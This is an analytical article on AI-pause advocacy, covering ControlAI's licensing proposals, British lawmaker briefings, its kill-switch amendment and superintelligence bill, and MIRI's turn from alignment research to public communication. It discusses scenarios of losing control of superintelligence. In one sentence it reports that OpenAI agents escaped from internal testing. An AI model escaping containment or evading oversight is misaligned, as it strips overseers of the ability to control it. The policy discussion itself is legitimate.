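The submission, ControlAI's *2025 AI Action Plan Comments* (2025), also describes how a national regulator could enforce the rules. Developers would need a licence for any training run above 10^25 operations, the same threshold at which PauseAI's halt would begin. Data centres would need a licence if they could perform more than 10^17 operations per second. At that speed, a 10^25 run would take a little over three years, so the rule would cover data centres far too small to train a frontier model quickly. A third licence would cover applications built on licensed models. A safety board could order the shutdown of dangerous models.

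For the international part, Miotti had already helped draft *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, which would ban AI development above a set amount of computing. *A Narrow Path* adds a joint laboratory called GUARD. A commenter described the core idea of *A Narrow Path* as a Manhattan Project for AI with a ban on competitors.

The rule against AI improving AI drew the most detailed criticism. It would allow a programming assistant to correct typos but forbid AI from playing "a major role" in AI research. starship006 thought companies would constantly fight over this line, and that it would end up either too strict to enforce or too weak to matter. ControlAI replied that the rule covers only "found systems", which developers obtain through mathematical optimisation instead of writing the code by hand. A critic pointed out that ChatGPT and almost every other useful AI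 system are made that way. The definition exempts ordinary software but doesn't resolve the dispute about modern AI.

Like PauseAI's proposal, the plan is vulnerable to more efficient training methods, as another commenter pointed out. Miotti accepts that computing power is only a proxy for ability and wants other safeguards too. He tells people who find worldwide control of a technology authoritarian that nobody may build a nuclear weapon in the backyard either. The comparison supports the principle of a ban, but bombs are easier to control because they need rare materials that inspectors can count, whereas better training methods can spread as text.

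### The Direct Institutional Plan

In March 2025 ControlAI turned these policies into a campaign. *The Direct Institutional Plan* has two steps. The first is to design policies against superintelligence and the technologies that lead to it. The second is to inform every relevant person in the democratic process, including lawmakers, officials, journalists and civil society groups, and ask each to take a public position. Any citizen can take part. By ControlAI's count, a pilot in Britain had gained more than 20 parliamentary supporters in under three months.

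The plan includes a ban on deliberately developing superintelligence, but ControlAI at first asked British politicians to sign a milder statement. The statement, which *Governance of the transition to AGI* (dw2, 2025) reproduced in May 2025, warned of extinction and urged the government to deliver "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". A politician could sign it without supporting a ban. According to Miotti, in September 2026 more than 70 parliamentarians publicly called on the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to adopt ControlAI's bill and prohibit superintelligence.

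### A first step, or a new strategy?

A sceptic might suspect that ControlAI campaigned against deepfakes to gain influence in Parliament. It spent six months on a cause that hardly anyone opposed, won supporters there, and later asked some of them to ban superintelligence. Lord Browne and Lord Clement-Jones backed both campaigns. Alex Sobel, another supporter of the deepfake ban, introduced the superintelligence bill in the Commons in September 2026.

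ControlAI was already interested in superintelligence before its deepfake campaign began, since its 2023 poll had asked about a global ban on smarter-than-human AI. It lists as an achievement that its deepfake allies came "chiefly" from outside the AI risk sphere, which suggests that it valued the wider reach. The deepfake proposal would also have established the principle that developers must prove their models safe, which ControlAI had reason to want for larger risks. But neither the proposal nor the campaign statement mentions extinction, and ControlAI's account of the campaign does not describe it as preparation for anything else.

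ControlAI's 2025 statements fit a change of method better. Longterm Wiki's *Designing the DIP* records its complaint that existing plans tackled only parts of the problem, and did so "secretively, slowly, and undemocratically". A deepfake campaign tackles a small part at best. ControlAI also wrote that nobody had genuinely tried the direct approach, which, taken literally, includes ControlAI. The group most likely kept its aim and gave up the indirect route, but only people who worked there in 2023 could say whether they chose deepfakes with the larger demand in mind.

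### Why ControlAI rejects a slowdown

By September 2026 the heads of several AI companies were calling for slower development. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Miotti replied that a slowdown "would do nothing to mitigate the extinction threat at hand". He argues that nobody can control a superintelligence, so it endangers every country no matter who builds it, and that a slower race still ends with somebody building it. He would let other AI development continue, including for science and defence. A coalition of strong countries would ban superintelligence at home and use agreements, deterrence and their control over advanced chips to keep others from building it. He says this "does not mean a global regulator", a change of emphasis from the international oversight system in *A Narrow Path*.

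ControlAI has also changed its threshold for banning AI. Its 2025 submission proposed forbidding AI that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks. Its current website, *Superintelligent AI*, defines superintelligence as AI "more powerful than any individual, any company, or any nation". A system that outperformed a skilled person at all office work would be forbidden under the 2025 proposal but might be legal under the website's definition.

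Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who also fears losing control of AI, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that a slowdown would give society more time to prepare and to solve the problems. His co-author Thomas Larsen wants development to take "maybe a decade or so" instead of one year. Miotti's own plan relies on the same benefit, since its 20 years are supposed to give scientists and governments time to work. His claim that slowing down does nothing is therefore too strong. His better point is that extra time helps only if people solve the control problem before it runs out, and that if they haven't, somebody must still be able to stop development.

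Some supporters of restraint want to prepare for that moment without a standing ban. IFP, a Washington think tank, proposes thresholds for automated AI research. If companies crossed one, incentives would steer their computing power and staff towards applying existing AI or making the research safer. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues for "building the brakes", so that governments could halt development if the evidence of danger grew stronger. ControlAI argued in its 2025 submission that once companies hand AI research over to AI, no country or company will control what happens next. If so, the decisive evidence could arrive too late for either proposal to work. Thresholds could work if the handover is gradual and the warning signs are clear, and there would then be less reason to give up benefits through a ban.

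Miotti has been less definite about when a ban should end. In 2024 he agreed with an interviewer's suggestion that humanity should hold off until it can understand and align these systems, which would make the ban a very long pause. His 2026 article gives no condition for lifting it.

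## ControlAI's briefings of lawmakers

The most visible part of the Direct Institutional Plan is a long series of meetings with politicians. In December 2024 ControlAI's staff began writing to members of the British Parliament, and sixteen months later 125 lawmakers had signed its statement on superintelligence. The fullest account of this work is a forum post by lgonza (2026) and a co-author. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, which some ControlAI staff founded and which trains volunteers to use the plan. They disclose the connection and let ControlAI comment on their draft before publication. Their figures for ControlAI come from its impact report, its website and its staff. Outsiders can check which lawmakers have taken a public stance but not how many meetings ControlAI held.

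### From a cold email to a bill

ControlAI's plan for Parliament is a five-stage funnel. Its staff write to lawmakers they do not know and offer a briefing. In the briefing, online or in person, an adviser explains the risk of extinction and then asks the lawmaker to sign a short statement. Signatories then speak out publicly in their own words, and finally use their position in Parliament to call debates and propose amendments or bills.

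Alex Sobel, a Labour MP from Leeds, has gone further through these stages than anyone else. He proposed an amendment with ControlAI's help in March 2026 and introduced the group's bill in September. He had earlier written in PoliticsHome that he had joined ControlAI's coalition of lawmakers.

ControlAI's *2025 Impact report* treats Britain as a trial of a method for other countries. Miotti, posting as Andrea (2026) on LessWrong, sets out the theory of change behind it. The theory starts from an "awareness gap", meaning that most leaders and voters have barely heard of the danger from superintelligence. Preventing superintelligence would take money, diplomatic effort and years of attention, and Miotti argues that countries will commit these only if their leaders and voters are deeply convinced of the danger.

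ControlAI expects that once enough people understand the risk, countries that take superintelligence at least as seriously as nuclear war will form a coalition. Their governments, backed by public demand, would pass national laws against developing it. They would also negotiate international agreements modelled on the treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, and enforce them through inspections and sanctions. The national laws would not be enough on their own. Mynet's *Yapay zekâda işler ciddileşti! “Çernobil boyutunda felaket” uyarısı geldi* quotes Miotti as saying that a national law would not stop somebody from building superintelligence elsewhere.

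The theory's first step requires politicians to hold a conviction strong enough to survive an economic downturn or pressure from Washington. A signature after one meeting shows that a politician found the case respectable, but it is weak evidence of that kind of conviction. Signatories' later actions are better evidence, and by September 2026 some had done a good deal.

### The British numbers

By 5 May 2026, 125 lawmakers had signed: 93 at Westminster, split almost equally between the House of Commons and the House of Lords, and 32 in the devolved legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. About three policy advisers had held more than 160 meetings, including a briefing for the prime minister's office. About 48.5 percent of the politicians who did not support the campaign before their meeting went on to sign.

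At that rate, meetings produced around 80 signatures at most, even if all 160 were with different lawmakers who had not yet signed. At least 40 people therefore signed in some other way, and lgonza mentions some who signed by email or before their meeting started. The rate also applies only to politicians who agreed to hear about extinction from AI. They were probably more open to the idea than those who ignored the invitation, so ControlAI could not expect half of Parliament to sign if it briefed every member.

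The advisers each averaged a little over three meetings per month, so finding lawmakers willing to meet probably limits the campaign more than the time meetings take.

lgonza also reports that ControlAI started with no parliamentary contacts at all. This is hard to believe, because its deepfake campaign had won over dozens of legislators, Sobel among them, only months earlier. ControlAI may have started cold on superintelligence, but it was not a stranger to Parliament.

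Constituents' emails have contributed much less than meetings. ControlAI's British subscribers had sent more than 10,000, which lgonza estimates led directly to between 5 and 10 signatures. That is 1,000 to 2,000 emails per signature, compared with about two meetings for each previously uncommitted lawmaker who signed. But an email costs ControlAI almost nothing once the tool exists, and a few emails from voters may persuade an MP to accept a briefing, an indirect effect that the estimate doesn't include.

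### What the lawmakers signed

The British statement opens with the warning about extinction that scientists and AI executives signed in May 2023. It then contrasts specialised AI, which helps growth, science and public services, with superintelligent AI, which "would compromise national and global security". Finally, it says that Britain can have the benefits and reduce the risks if it keeps its promise of binding regulation on the most powerful systems.

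The signatories therefore state as their own view that superintelligence would threaten security, but on extinction they only report, accurately, what others have said. They request regulation short of a ban, which Labour had promised when it won power in 2024, so a Labour MP could sign while asking only that the government keep its promise.

ControlAI's Canadian statement goes much further, and its signatories endorse the policy ControlAI wants. According to AI Governance Tracker's *ControlAI Canada Campaign Statement on Superintelligent AI*, it puts the extinction risk on a par with nuclear war and calls for Canada to negotiate a "trust but verify" regime that would prohibit superintelligence.

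People in Britain sometimes blur this difference. Lord Clement-Jones told the Lords in January 2026 that more than 100 parliamentarians backed ControlAI's campaign, then listed a ban on superintelligence among its proposals. Both points were correct, but a listener could easily have concluded that all those parliamentarians had asked for a ban.

### Two debates in the House of Lords

Both debates were questions for short debate, in which peers speak for a few minutes each, a minister replies and nobody votes. Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative, opened the first on 8 January 2026. He thanked ControlAI for helping him prepare his speech, according to Parallel Parliament (2026), a site that republishes the official record. He asked the government to acknowledge that superintelligence could cause extinction, to prevent its development in Britain and to champion an international agreement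 against it. Baroness Ritchie, who sits with Labour, also cited briefings by ControlAI's advisers.

Several speakers had other worries. Baroness Kidron was concerned that Britain relies on American suppliers whose systems it can neither inspect nor replace. Baroness Bennett, a Green, began by calling herself somewhat sceptical and said there was a great deal of hype about human-level AI. Baroness Harding recalled the Warnock committee, which in the 1980s proposed a 14-day limit on research with human embryos when scientists could keep them alive for only about two days. She wanted ethicists and others to decide what AI should be allowed to do before it can do it, as the committee had done for embryo research.

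Lord Leong replied for the government that existing regulators should regulate most AI where people use it. Clement-Jones interrupted to ask whether this would leave the developers of general AI unregulated. Leong answered that AI has many layers and that the government was still working out which to regulate. He personally doubted that one bill could cover everything.

Three weeks later Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, who also thanked ControlAI, asked what plans the government had for an international moratorium on superintelligent AI. Parallel Parliament (2026) records ten speakers before the minister, and they divided about evenly. Hunt and four others supported a moratorium or an international prohibition. The other five doubted it or opposed it:

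- Baroness Neville-Jones thought a moratorium highly desirable but impossible while Donald Trump was president.
- Lord Tarassenko considered it unenforceable, a view he had formed after talking to colleagues at the AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. He suggested giving the AI Security Institute legal power to test models.
- Lord Patel said moratoriums would not work and preferred measured regulation alongside other countries.
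- Lord Stevenson hoped the government had no plan to suppress superintelligence at all.
- Lord Markham warned that a one-sided halt would leave the field to North Korea or al-Qaeda, because superintelligence would be easier to hide than a nuclear weapons programme.

Hunt and Clement-Jones had precedents for agreement in bad times, including the ban on chemical weapons and the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer. But Markham's objection is about detection, and a precedent answers it only if inspectors could find a secret training run as easily as a factory making refrigerants. ControlAI's answer would be to control advanced chips. Markham's case was stronger against a British moratorium than against the international one in Hunt's question.

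Baroness Lloyd, the minister, defended regulating AI at the point of use, would not speculate about new laws and did not take up the moratorium. ControlAI had brought its subject to debate in the Lords twice in a month, but the government's position had not changed.

### The "kill switch" amendment

On 18 March 2026 Sobel tabled an amendment, drafted with ControlAI's input, to a cybersecurity bill. The amendment would let the government take "last-resort powers" to shut down data centres or the AI systems running in them (UK Parliament, *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2026). Eleven MPs co-sponsored it: seven Labour, two Conservative, one Plaid Cymru and one independent.

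A minister could use the powers only with reasonable grounds to believe that an important computer network had been compromised, that an AI system had helped to cause this, and that the result threatened a catastrophe, such as widespread disruption of essential services or severe harm to human life. The minister would have to explain the order to Parliament within seven days. Data centres would need equipment that lets them obey such an order, and they would have to rehearse doing so.

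ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* claims that the clause defines superintelligence and could be the first law to do so. This reading is generous, because the phrase "superintelligent AI" appears once, in a list of possible causes of emergencies that ministers would have to review every six months. The powers don't depend on the phrase, and the clause wouldn't stop a company from developing superintelligence.

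The clause might also leave out a case that ControlAI fears. It covers AI systems "made available" to a substantial number of people in Britain or to providers of essential services, which may not include a model that escaped from internal testing, as OpenAI's agents did that July.

Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) shows that MPs considered the clause together with many others on 16 June. The government had rejected the idea of a kill switch by September, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

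### Sobel's bill to ban superintelligence

On 8 September 2026 Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* confirms that ControlAI wrote it. The bill defines superintelligence as an AI system that could seriously damage British security because it could defeat, evade or displace the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police.

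Nobody can safely test for that by building the system and seeing whether the army can stop it. ControlAI's draft *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* would therefore also regulate three kinds of "precursor". Suppliers of computing power would have to record who uses it. Developers would have to take precautions against improving four skills in their models: breaking into computer systems, manipulating people into causing serious harm, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technologies such as biological weapons. The bill would also ban AI that does AI research with little human direction.

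Anyone who intentionally or recklessly developed superintelligence, or helped to, could go to prison for life. A company could be fined £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, and the court would normally have to order its models destroyed.

These offences could cover more than the title suggests. Suppose a British security firm trained a model to break into networks by itself so that clients could find their weak points. The draft treats work designed to improve that skill as facilitating superintelligence, and rules out good intentions as a defence. The firm's engineers could face the same maximum sentence as someone who deliberately tried to overpower the government. A sympathetic committee of MPs would probably want to narrow this. It would also have drafting errors to correct, such as a penalty that refers to a subsection about ministers' reviews instead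 of the one that creates the offence.

The bill is unlikely to get that far. UK Parliament (2026) listed Sobel's motion under the Ten Minute Rule, which gives a backbencher ten minutes to ask the Commons for permission to introduce a bill. MPs often use the procedure to publicise a cause. Bills introduced this way are private member's bills, which seldom become law without government support because they get little parliamentary time. The second reading of Sobel's bill, the first debate on its principles, is due on 13 November 2026.

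The government has said it will not back the bill. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that ministers were still exploring narrower measures against risks to national security. When more than 70 MPs and peers asked Andy Burnham to support the ban, the government answered that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

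Those 70 are still an important result for ControlAI, because they asked for the ban itself. If all of them were among the 125 who had signed by May, more than half of that group had gone from calling for regulation to calling for a ban. Besides ControlAI's lobbying, another possible reason is the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic engineer who warned as he left that the people building superintelligence believe it could kill everyone. Miotti dates the lawmakers' appeal to three days later. ControlAI already had a bill and a list of sympathetic lawmakers, which probably explains the quick response.

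### Canada, Germany and the United States

In Canada, one employee met 100 lawmakers in about nine months, or roughly eleven a month. The British advisers averaged a little over three meetings each, so either Canadian politicians are easier to reach or ControlAI has become better at reaching lawmakers. The signatories of the Canadian statement include Liberals, Conservatives, senators and a Bloc Québécois MP who signed on behalf of his party's MPs.

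ControlAI says its work also led to a series of hearings on superintelligence in the Canadian Parliament. Miotti and a colleague testified, as did people from MIRI and the Future of Life Institute. The witness list suggests that ControlAI and its allies had some influence over the hearings, but the committee might have taken up AI risk anyway.

ControlAI has one employee in Germany as well. By Andrea's count, the number of lawmakers briefed in Canada and Germany combined rose from about 50 to over 100 in the two months before March 2026. ControlAI has reported meetings in Germany but no statement, hearing or bill.

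In the United States, ControlAI says it has briefed over 100 "members of Congress and staff" since mid-2025. An earlier breakdown by lgonza lists 18 members, plus staff in more than 90 congressional offices, so most of the American meetings were with aides, who cannot vote but often shape what a member does. ControlAI also says that citizens have used its tools to send more than 195,000 messages to elected officials. It has also drafted a ban for Congress.

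### Was the British campaign unusually fast?

lgonza and the co-author compare ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and conclude that its outreach was among the fastest and most efficient they found. They give totals and durations for each campaign, from which one can work out the rates. Two of the eight did not recruit national lawmakers at all: the Palestine Solidarity Campaign (PSC) signed up local councillors, and Greenpeace collected pledges from voters. The table leaves those out. A staff-month is one person working on Parliament full-time for a month.

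| Campaign | Lawmakers | Months | Per month | Staff for Parliament | Per staff-month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 | 16 | 7.8 | about 3 | 2.6 |
| The Big Ask | 412 | 42 | 9.8 | 10–20 | 0.5–1.0 |
| People's Pledge | 87 | 12 | 7.3 | 3–5 | 1.5–2.4 |
| Zero Hour | 246 | 66 | 3.7 | 1–2 | 1.9–3.7 |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group | about 50 | 36 | 1.4 | 0.5–2 | 0.7–2.8 |
| Results UK | over 375 | 480 | 0.8 | 6–8 | 0.1 |
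| Conservative Environment Network | 130 at its peak | 180 | 0.7 | 3–5 | 0.1–0.2 |

The Big Ask, a Friends of the Earth campaign for a climate law, won lawmakers' support faster than ControlAI. Zero Hour, which campaigns for a climate and nature bill, was slower but may have gained more supporters per employee. The two slowest, Results UK and the Conservative Environment Network, are poor comparisons because neither was trying to collect signatures quickly. Results UK counts memberships of parliamentary groups over 40 years, and the Conservative Environment Network is a standing caucus.

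ControlAI's total also includes peers and members of devolved legislatures as well as MPs, whereas the Big Ask and the People's Pledge, which campaigned for a referendum on the European Union, counted only MPs. About 47 of ControlAI's signatories were MPs, or 2.9 a month. Zero Hour signed up 192 MPs, also 2.9 a month, with fewer parliamentary staff than ControlAI. The People's Pledge signed up 7.3 a month and the Big Ask 9.8.

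These comparisons are also unfair to ControlAI in some ways. A campaign usually wins its easiest supporters first, so Zero Hour's average over five and a half years probably understates its early pace. The Big Ask collected signatures on an early day motion, a formal statement of opinion that MPs can easily sign. A coalition of more than 100 organisations backed it, and about 200,000 people wrote to their MPs. Boris Johnson joined the People's Pledge within ten days of its launch, when polls already showed a majority for a referendum. Many lawmakers had never heard of the danger ControlAI was raising.

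But the study gives that novelty too much weight. It rates ControlAI's request as a "first", although the government had already promised to regulate the most powerful AI. It also says that ControlAI had fewer resources than any comparable campaign, though its own table shows a smaller parliamentary team for Zero Hour and a smaller overall staff for the People's Pledge. ControlAI recruited quickly for a small group with an unfamiliar cause, but the figures do not show that it was exceptional.

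The study reports that ControlAI reached about 8.9 percent of "all parliamentarians", against 6.8 percent of all councillors for the PSC, but the first figure appears to rest on a mismatch. If 125 people are 8.9 percent of the total, there must be about 1,400 parliamentarians. The Commons had 647 members in June 2026, according to Beyond the Vote's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Remaining Stages* (2026), and the Lords roughly accounts for the rest. The study therefore appears to count the 32 devolved signatories but exclude their legislatures from the total. Those legislatures had 279 seats when the count ended, and including them lowers the share to about 7.4 percent. Counting only Westminster gives 93 out of 1,400, or 6.6 percent, slightly below the councillors' figure.

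### Who meets ministers

The study also compares ControlAI's meetings with ministers to the AI industry's. It found at least 530 AI-related meetings between ministers and companies or other supporters of the industry in government records from the last quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025. The department responsible for technology held 314 of these meetings, about five a week. ControlAI had about one ministerial meeting in total and none with that department.

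The paper acknowledges that the two sets of meetings are not directly comparable. Companies concentrate on ministers, whose meetings the government publishes, while ControlAI concentrates on backbenchers, whose meetings nobody has to disclose. A minister may meet Google to discuss a data centre or a contract, and one who does discuss safety may ask hard questions. The count therefore doesn't measure how much the companies influenced policy on superintelligence. It does point to a weakness in how ControlAI has carried out its plan, which calls for briefing the executive as well as Parliament. ControlAI has met hardly any ministers, although they control most of the time for legislation.

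## MIRI's turn from research to public communication

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had spent most of the previous two decades on research. It turned to public communication because its leaders no longer believed the research would succeed in time. MIRI decided to ask for a worldwide halt from the start, whereas ControlAI first asked British lawmakers to sign a statement that stopped short of a ban.

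### Why MIRI lost hope in its own research

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000, with Brian and Sabine Atkins, to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible. They assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think this was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment, according to MIRI's January 2024 mission and strategy update. For some years it mainly tried to build a community of people who cared about existential risk. In 2013 it took up "agent foundations", mathematical work on how an ideal reasoner would form beliefs and make decisions, and in 2017 it moved to research that involved more engineering.

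In December 2020 Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, wrote that the 2017 effort had "largely failed". He and Yudkowsky spent the next two years looking for a better plan, and in late 2021 Yudkowsky wrote that he saw no way out through hard work alone. So they had given up on their main research programme before ChatGPT existed.

MIRI's leaders thought that most alignment researchers, including MIRI's own, worked on side issues or assumed away the hardest parts of the problem. Yudkowsky guessed in 2023 that making superhuman AI safe could take 30 years or more. In a poll that autumn, MIRI's researchers gave a median forecast of nine years until AGI. If both were right, AGI would arrive about two decades before the safety work was finished.

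A reader of the update thought MIRI was giving up too early. The reader estimated that only 10 to 20 people had ever tried an original approach to alignment, and that many of them shared the same assumptions. Physicists had similarly spent decades looking for the ether, a substance that was supposed to carry light, before Einstein showed that they didn't need it. The comparison is a good reason not to treat a few related failures as proof that a problem is hopeless. But MIRI needed a breakthrough before AGI arrived, and nobody could ensure that one would come in time.

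Lisa Thiergart, MIRI's research manager, also disagreed with the new priorities in a footnote to the update. She thought research remained MIRI's greatest strength beyond the short term. She wanted more research to support safety standards and to persuade government scientists, regulators and decision-makers at AI companies. She expected these groups to respond better to technical evidence than to philosophical arguments written for the public.

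### Yudkowsky's article in TIME

On 29 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published its letter asking for a six-month pause. The same day, Yudkowsky (2023) explained in *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough* why he had not signed. He thought six months would be better than nothing, but that the letter understated the danger and asked for too little.

He wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. Countries would shut down large chip clusters, track every advanced chip sold, and cap the computing power anyone could use to train a system. They would lower the cap as training methods became more efficient.

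To enforce the halt, Yudkowsky wrote, countries in the agreement should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" if a country outside it built a computing cluster. He also wrote that countries with nuclear weapons should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange if that was necessary to prevent large training runs.

According to MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (Stewart, 2024), the article was the most viewed page on TIME's website for a week and led to questions at a White House press briefing. Some of the attention went to its line about airstrikes, which Futurism quoted after summarising the enforcement plan as "hell to pay" for violators.

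Commenting on MIRI's later announcement of its new leaders, an employee who had helped edit the article called the airstrike wording a mistake. The employee said MIRI had not foreseen how people would take it and would otherwise have made the meaning clearer. Better wording might have stressed that Yudkowsky meant governments enforcing a treaty, but it could not have removed the main objection, because his willingness to risk war follows from his premises. If a forbidden training run would kill everyone, as he believes, even a terrible war is a smaller disaster. Readers who think the run would probably produce a better chatbot will find the proposal appalling however it is worded.

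### New leaders and a new order of priorities

MIRI had long avoided telling outsiders how powerful AI might become, for fear that someone would be inspired to build it faster. It was also used to technologists dismissing its arguments and had assumed everyone else would too. In 2023 its staff found ordinary listeners far more receptive. Yudkowsky wrote in TIME that people outside the industry tended to say "maybe we should not build AGI, then" when they first heard of the danger.

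MIRI reorganised during the same months and announced the changes in October. Malo Bourgon, who had handled much of the daily management for years, became chief executive. Soares became president, and Yudkowsky became chair of the board, in recognition of the influence his views already had. Gretta Duleba, a former engineering manager at Google, joined to run communications. Soares said that morale had been low in recent years and that public interest in AI had created opportunities that Bourgon was better placed to pursue.

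In December 2023 Bourgon was one of sixteen guests at a US Senate forum on doomsday risks. Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, began by asking each of them how likely AI was to lead to a doomsday scenario. Bourgon's *Written statement* (2023) described MIRI as a research non-profit that studies the technical problems of making smarter-than-human AI safe. This description was slightly out of date, because MIRI had already said that research was no longer its top priority.

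The January 2024 update put policy and communications ahead of research. The policy objective was to get the major governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood it far better and could keep it out of reckless hands. MIRI still wants humanity to build such systems eventually. Soares and Yudkowsky think people at their present level of ability should not attempt alignment at all, and should first find ways to make humans more intelligent so that they could solve it. According to the update, this was their own view, and others at MIRI had more hope for ordinary research.

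### The case against asking for less

Duleba set out MIRI's communications strategy in May 2024. MIRI wants the major powers to shut down frontier AI development everywhere, because it believes nothing less will prevent a misaligned system from destroying humanity. Her argument is mainly about what happens when such a large demand enters ordinary politics.

Politicians trade concessions to build majorities, so a bill to stop large training runs might pass committee with an exemption for the army, a higher threshold and fewer inspectors. Such concessions are tolerable in most laws, since a clean-air act that removes half the soot still saves many lives. But if a single superintelligence can kill everyone, a treaty that lets one project continue may not save anyone.

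Duleba concludes that politicians will pass and enforce strong enough laws "if and only if" they understand that building such a system would kill everyone, including their own children. Because politicians cannot learn this from campaigners who leave it out, MIRI states its full view. It hopes to "shatter" the Overton window, while other groups try to shift it.

She gives two more reasons for bluntness. Many people at more diplomatic organisations agree with MIRI in private but say something milder in public, so few groups are making the full case. She also thinks audiences are tired of political performance and can tell when someone is manipulating them.

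MIRI makes one request short of a halt, asking governments and AI companies to install an "off-switch", meaning the international controls on computing power and the working procedures that would let them halt dangerous development as soon as they decide to. This is consistent with MIRI's argument because an off-switch prepares for a halt rather than replacing it. In June 2026 Anthropic said the world would benefit from having the option to slow or temporarily pause development. MIRI welcomed the statement and told its readers that this was an excellent time to ask politicians for the halt itself.

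The weakest step in MIRI's argument is "only if". Governments often do drastic things for mixed reasons, and a prime minister might support a halt because she fears a rival's AI or mass unemployment. ControlAI's milder first request in Britain also didn't stop lawmakers from asking for a ban later. MIRI could fairly reply that ControlAI's advisers talk about extinction in their briefings, and that the bargaining it fears starts only when a government takes up a bill.

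### Allies, credibility and confidence

Several people told Duleba that MIRI should stay within the Overton window and save its credibility. She replied that MIRI understood how politics usually worked and had chosen a different approach. It accepted that some people would discount it or stop inviting it in the short term, and expected a reputation for straight talk to be worth more later. She acknowledged that MIRI was new to this work and very likely making some mistakes.

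The brothers Jeremie and Edouard Harris share much of MIRI's fear but prefer another approach. Their company, Gladstone AI, wrote an assessment of catastrophic AI risk for the US government. In an October 2026 interview with Shapira, *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, Jeremie answered a question about preparing to bomb rogue data centres by saying that "certain things don't have to be said". He called a treaty a non-starter because the US Senate would have to ratify it. The brothers expect a deadly AI accident to push the American and Chinese presidents into a direct deal, and they want Washington to prepare the means to enforce it.

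Soares told Exame in *'Se eu estiver certo, não haverá sobreviventes'* (2026) that an agreement between the United States and China alone would be enough. The two countries would monitor advanced chips as they monitor the material for nuclear bombs, and he noted that governments often reach such agreements quickly in a crisis. The Harrises also expect a crisis to produce the deal, but they worry more about verification and say nobody yet has the technology to confirm with confidence that China has stopped.

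MIRI's bluntness is less likely to harm the wider movement if officials can tell MIRI apart from its more diplomatic allies. An official who first hears about AI risk through Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark about airstrikes on data centers may not make that distinction.

Another danger is that MIRI may be wrong in public, or look wrong. One commenter on the January update worried that if alignment seemed to improve over the next few years, MIRI might lose so much credibility that nobody would listen to its other warnings. This could happen even if the progress were fake, the commenter argued, because most people couldn't tell. Another reader replied that MIRI should say what it thinks, and that people ought to trust it less if it proves wrong about alignment. Someone replying on MIRI's side added that its public case does not rest on this one claim.

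The exchange settles what MIRI should do if it is mistaken, though it offers little guidance if MIRI is right but looks mistaken. Some critics already cite today's chatbots as evidence against MIRI because the chatbots mostly do what people ask. However, OpenAI's chief scientist still considers the problem unsolved.

Matthew Barnett, who had disputed MIRI's views for years, made the fullest case that it is overconfident in his response to the communications strategy it posted on LessWrong. As he understood them, several people at MIRI put the chance of extinction this century above 80 percent without a global pause. He put the chance below 20 percent. He complained that they relied on analogies and made no new predictions that anyone could check before the catastrophe they expected, and he thought it premature to shut down a field on that basis.

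MIRI's defenders answered that an outcome can be easier to foresee than the path to it. For example, people can predict that a strong chess program will beat them without being able to predict its moves. Barnett said that this comparison assumes most of what MIRI has to prove: that humans and AI would be opponents, that the AIs would act as a single player, and that this player would want to win. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, thought that MIRI's theory and its more hopeful rivals predict much the same events until it is nearly too late, which would be unfortunate but would not be evidence against MIRI. He considered MIRI better than the average intellectual at making checkable claims, though not the best in the field.

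Barnett's objection weakens MIRI's claim to certainty more than its demand for a halt. A reader of *The Problem*, MIRI's introduction to its case for newcomers, made a similar complaint. He said he would have been less critical if it had concluded only that AI is extremely dangerous and survival uncertain. Someone could accept that conclusion, or a 15 percent chance of extinction, and still want a halt.

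Soares now argues this way himself, telling Exame that people on a bus heading for a cliff should stop it before they discuss the exact odds of surviving the fall. In October 2026, IBTimes UK's *AI Safety Leader Halts Retirement Savings, Fearing Technology Could Wipe Out Humanity* reported that he put the chance of extinction within a decade above 50 percent.

But stopping a bus does almost no harm. A worldwide halt to AI development would delay new medicines and might have to be enforced by war, and Barnett expects AI to be very good for people now alive. The probability therefore matters a great deal for how far governments should go, even if it matters less for whether they should act at all.

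### What the staff do now

MIRI's technical research shrank gradually. Bourgon, Soares and Yudkowsky disagreed about which technical work was promising, so in 2023 the board gave each of them a budget to fund his own choices. The agent foundations team left in mid-2024, and its members continued their work independently. According to a later job advertisement, MIRI divides its efforts largely between communications and technical governance research, the study of how governments could limit AI and check that others comply.

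The technical governance team began in spring 2024 with two researchers, Thiergart and Peter Barnett. Its first tasks included finding gaps in companies' scaling policies, answering official consultations and advising policymakers. Its paper *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) compares four futures. In one, countries build an off-switch for advanced AI and then halt its development. In the others, the United States tries to gain sole control of advanced AI, governments regulate as lightly as they do today, or rival states hold each other back by sabotage. The team considers every future except the halt unacceptably dangerous. MIRI held that view before the team existed, so the paper is better read as a detailed statement of MIRI's position than as independent support for it. The team has also written a sample treaty to show that a halt is feasible.

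The communications strategy names four audiences:

- Policymakers and their staff come first, since they can enact a halt.
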